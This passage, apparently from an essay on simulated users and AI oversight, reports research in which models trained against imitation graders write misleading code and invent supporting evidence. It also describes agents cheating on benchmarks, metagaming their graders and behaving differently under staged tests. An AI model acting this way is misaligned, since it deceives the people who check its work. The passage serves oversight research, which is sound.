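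If the two models in fact agreed in this way on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models gave and how confident they were. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

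*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) adds newer evidence for the same conclusion. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A team with several simulated users should therefore be wary of ignoring a complaint because only one simulated user made it, though checking every complaint means more false alarms.

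The overlap may be smaller or larger in forecasting or usability than in law exams. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Song's results are somewhat more encouraging. Two Claude reviews overlapped by 52% in the errors they found, while reviews by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. Using another company's model adds variety, but far less than the independent case in the table requires.

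### When the simulated user becomes the target

Developers often train a model by rewarding outputs that score well. If the score comes from a simulated user, the model learns to satisfy that user. For example, if a simulated guest approves any booking page that ends with "Booking confirmed", training will favour pages that display the message, whether or not the hotel receives the booking.

The simulated guest might be happy with something that real guests dislike, such as a long page of instructions, but a test with a few real guests would soon reveal that. Simulated and real guests might also both be reassured by "Booking confirmed", with the real guests discovering the problem only when they arrive at the hotel.

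*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated something like the second problem in programming tasks. The researchers first watched students check programs and found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests. They then imitated this kind of checker in training by rewarding a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the task, out of about 34 on average. The imitation's verdicts matched people's nearly as closely as people's matched one another's, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63.

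Ten students then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it, and earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time for programs from before the training and 45.7% of the time for programs from after it. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the students thought of.

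In a similar experiment, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. After it was trained with a reward that imitated people's judgments on this task, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

Both experiments used small models that are now old, and a reward based on all the tests would probably have produced better programs. But the experiments show why making simulated users more realistic isn't enough. A realistic simulation of a hurried checker misses the same errors the checker would, and training can exploit that. A team can cause a weaker version of the same problem without training. If an agent makes 50 versions of a page and the team keeps the one that simulated users like best, the team is also selecting for whatever fools those users.

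There are signs that current models take into account how they will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pleasing AI graders but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, and neither source shows that training against simulated users caused the behaviour.

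### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

A similar gap between scores and acceptance appears in ordinary software. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real problems from open-source projects and uses automated tests to check whether they have solved them. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

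The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI by 68%, so that a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

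A maintainer is in a sense a user of the code, because they have to keep working with it. Passing the tests was a poor guide to whether the code was fit for this user, just as agents in the data table study passed the tests without delivering a usable library. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could have revised the change after a review. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The newest model in its study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

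Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular solution, so the tests may reject other valid ones. METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems. In this sample, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

### Two results from August 2026

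Two studies published in August 2026 give very different impressions of how much safety research AI can do. Agents outperformed experienced researchers in one study, but the best model did much worse than them in the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each one, five agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model and compared their scores for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

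share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the researchers could not. The agents' winning score was also the highest of about 150, so luck probably raised it.

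The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether models could judge research that nobody had carried out yet. It asked them which of two safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and the researchers felt confident. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

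Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to say which models were better. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often (69% of the time) on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. Their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and nobody has carried out the research to see which proposals would succeed. A model that disagreed with them might sometimes have judged better.

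The two studies differ mainly in who or what decided whether the work was good. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people had already learned to measure, so an agent could use a benchmark to check whether its method had worked. Baig and colleagues chose a task with no such measure. Other results fit this explanation. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts when it could choose experiments and learn from their results. In *rTaste* (2026), by contrast, agents had to choose between experiments before running them, and were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

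Even a good measure needs protection from cheating. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others imitated the benchmark in their training data or hid a forbidden step. People also still have to decide which measures are worth improving, as frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*.

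Usability resembles the first study if a team is willing to watch people use the product and count how many succeed. This is slow, so the team may be tempted to count simulated users' successes instead. An agent could then keep raising that count, but it would measure only how well the product suits the simulated users.

### A wider view or false assurance

On an optimistic reading, simulated use lets overseers see failures they would not have looked for. A person who receives 500 small applications from an agent might open five. Simulated users can try all 500 and report that in one, a form loses its contents at the last step, which the overseer can confirm in a minute. It doesn't matter much if the simulated users miss most of the problems or are too polite, as long as some of their reports are correct and the false ones don't take long to check.

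In the pessimistic case, the overseer mostly receives reports that everything works. Agents have looked more successful with simulated customers than they were with people, and models can be lenient towards their own work. An overseer who trusts such reports may stop testing with people. As models improve, simulated users will also find fewer problems, partly because the products are better and partly because builder and tester both overlook the defects that remain. The overseer can't tell from the reports alone how much of the decline comes from better products.

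Both readings can be true in the same company. The team benefits from fixing the lost form, but the manager who reads "499 applications passed" learns much less than it seems.

### What tests with real people can settle

To find out which reading fits its own case, a company could regularly have people test a random sample of the products its simulated users approved. In the earlier example, about 2.2% of the approved products would be defective if the tester's misses were independent, and about 6.3% if the tester shared half of the builder's misunderstandings. Among 200 approved products, people should find about four defective ones in the first case and about 12 or 13 in the second. If the company treated eight or more as a sign of shared misunderstandings, it would be wrong about 7% of the time in either case. With only 20 products, people would usually find none or one in either case,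 so the company would learn little about which case applied.

Those figures assume that human tests reveal every defect, which they don't. But a company also learns from the kinds of difficulty that people had and simulated users missed. If simulated users report most of these kinds in other products, they may have missed them here by chance, but if they never report them, adding more simulated users won't help.

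The company should also watch how the results change, particularly if it uses simulated users to train or select its products. If simulated users' success rises from 70% to 95% while people's stays at 60%, the products are adapting to the simulation. The company has to keep the people's results out of the training, or the next test with people will be less informative.

These tests work well when people can tell that something has gone wrong. When they can't, someone also has to check the outcome independently, for example by looking at whether the hotel received the booking.

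| Simulated users | Real users | Independent check of the outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Struggle or complain | Good or bad | The simulation misses a problem that people notice |
| Struggle or complain | Satisfied | Good | The simulation raises a false alarm |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Bad | The failure is invisible to users, real and simulated |

The PGP 5.0 test had such a check, which showed that one participant's encryption had never happened, though it was supposedly happening invisibly. Wen and colleagues likewise needed a full set of tests to discover that students were approving more incorrect programs. Asking more students for their opinion would have hidden the problem further.

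An independent check is harder when the harm comes late or affects someone other than the user. Users of a budgeting app may be happy with its advice but lose money over the next ten years. To detect this, the company would have to compare its users' finances with those of similar people who didn't use the app, and by then it would have sold the app to many others.

Tools for overseeing AI can have the same problem. Suppose an agent builds a monitor to warn people when other agents do something dangerous. Its users see no warnings for a month and are satisfied, but they can't tell whether nothing dangerous happened or the monitor missed something. They could stage some dangerous actions and count the warnings, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT, but this tests only for dangers that someone has thought of. An agent that recognises a staged test may also behave differently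 in it. OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra "does not establish reliability across settings".
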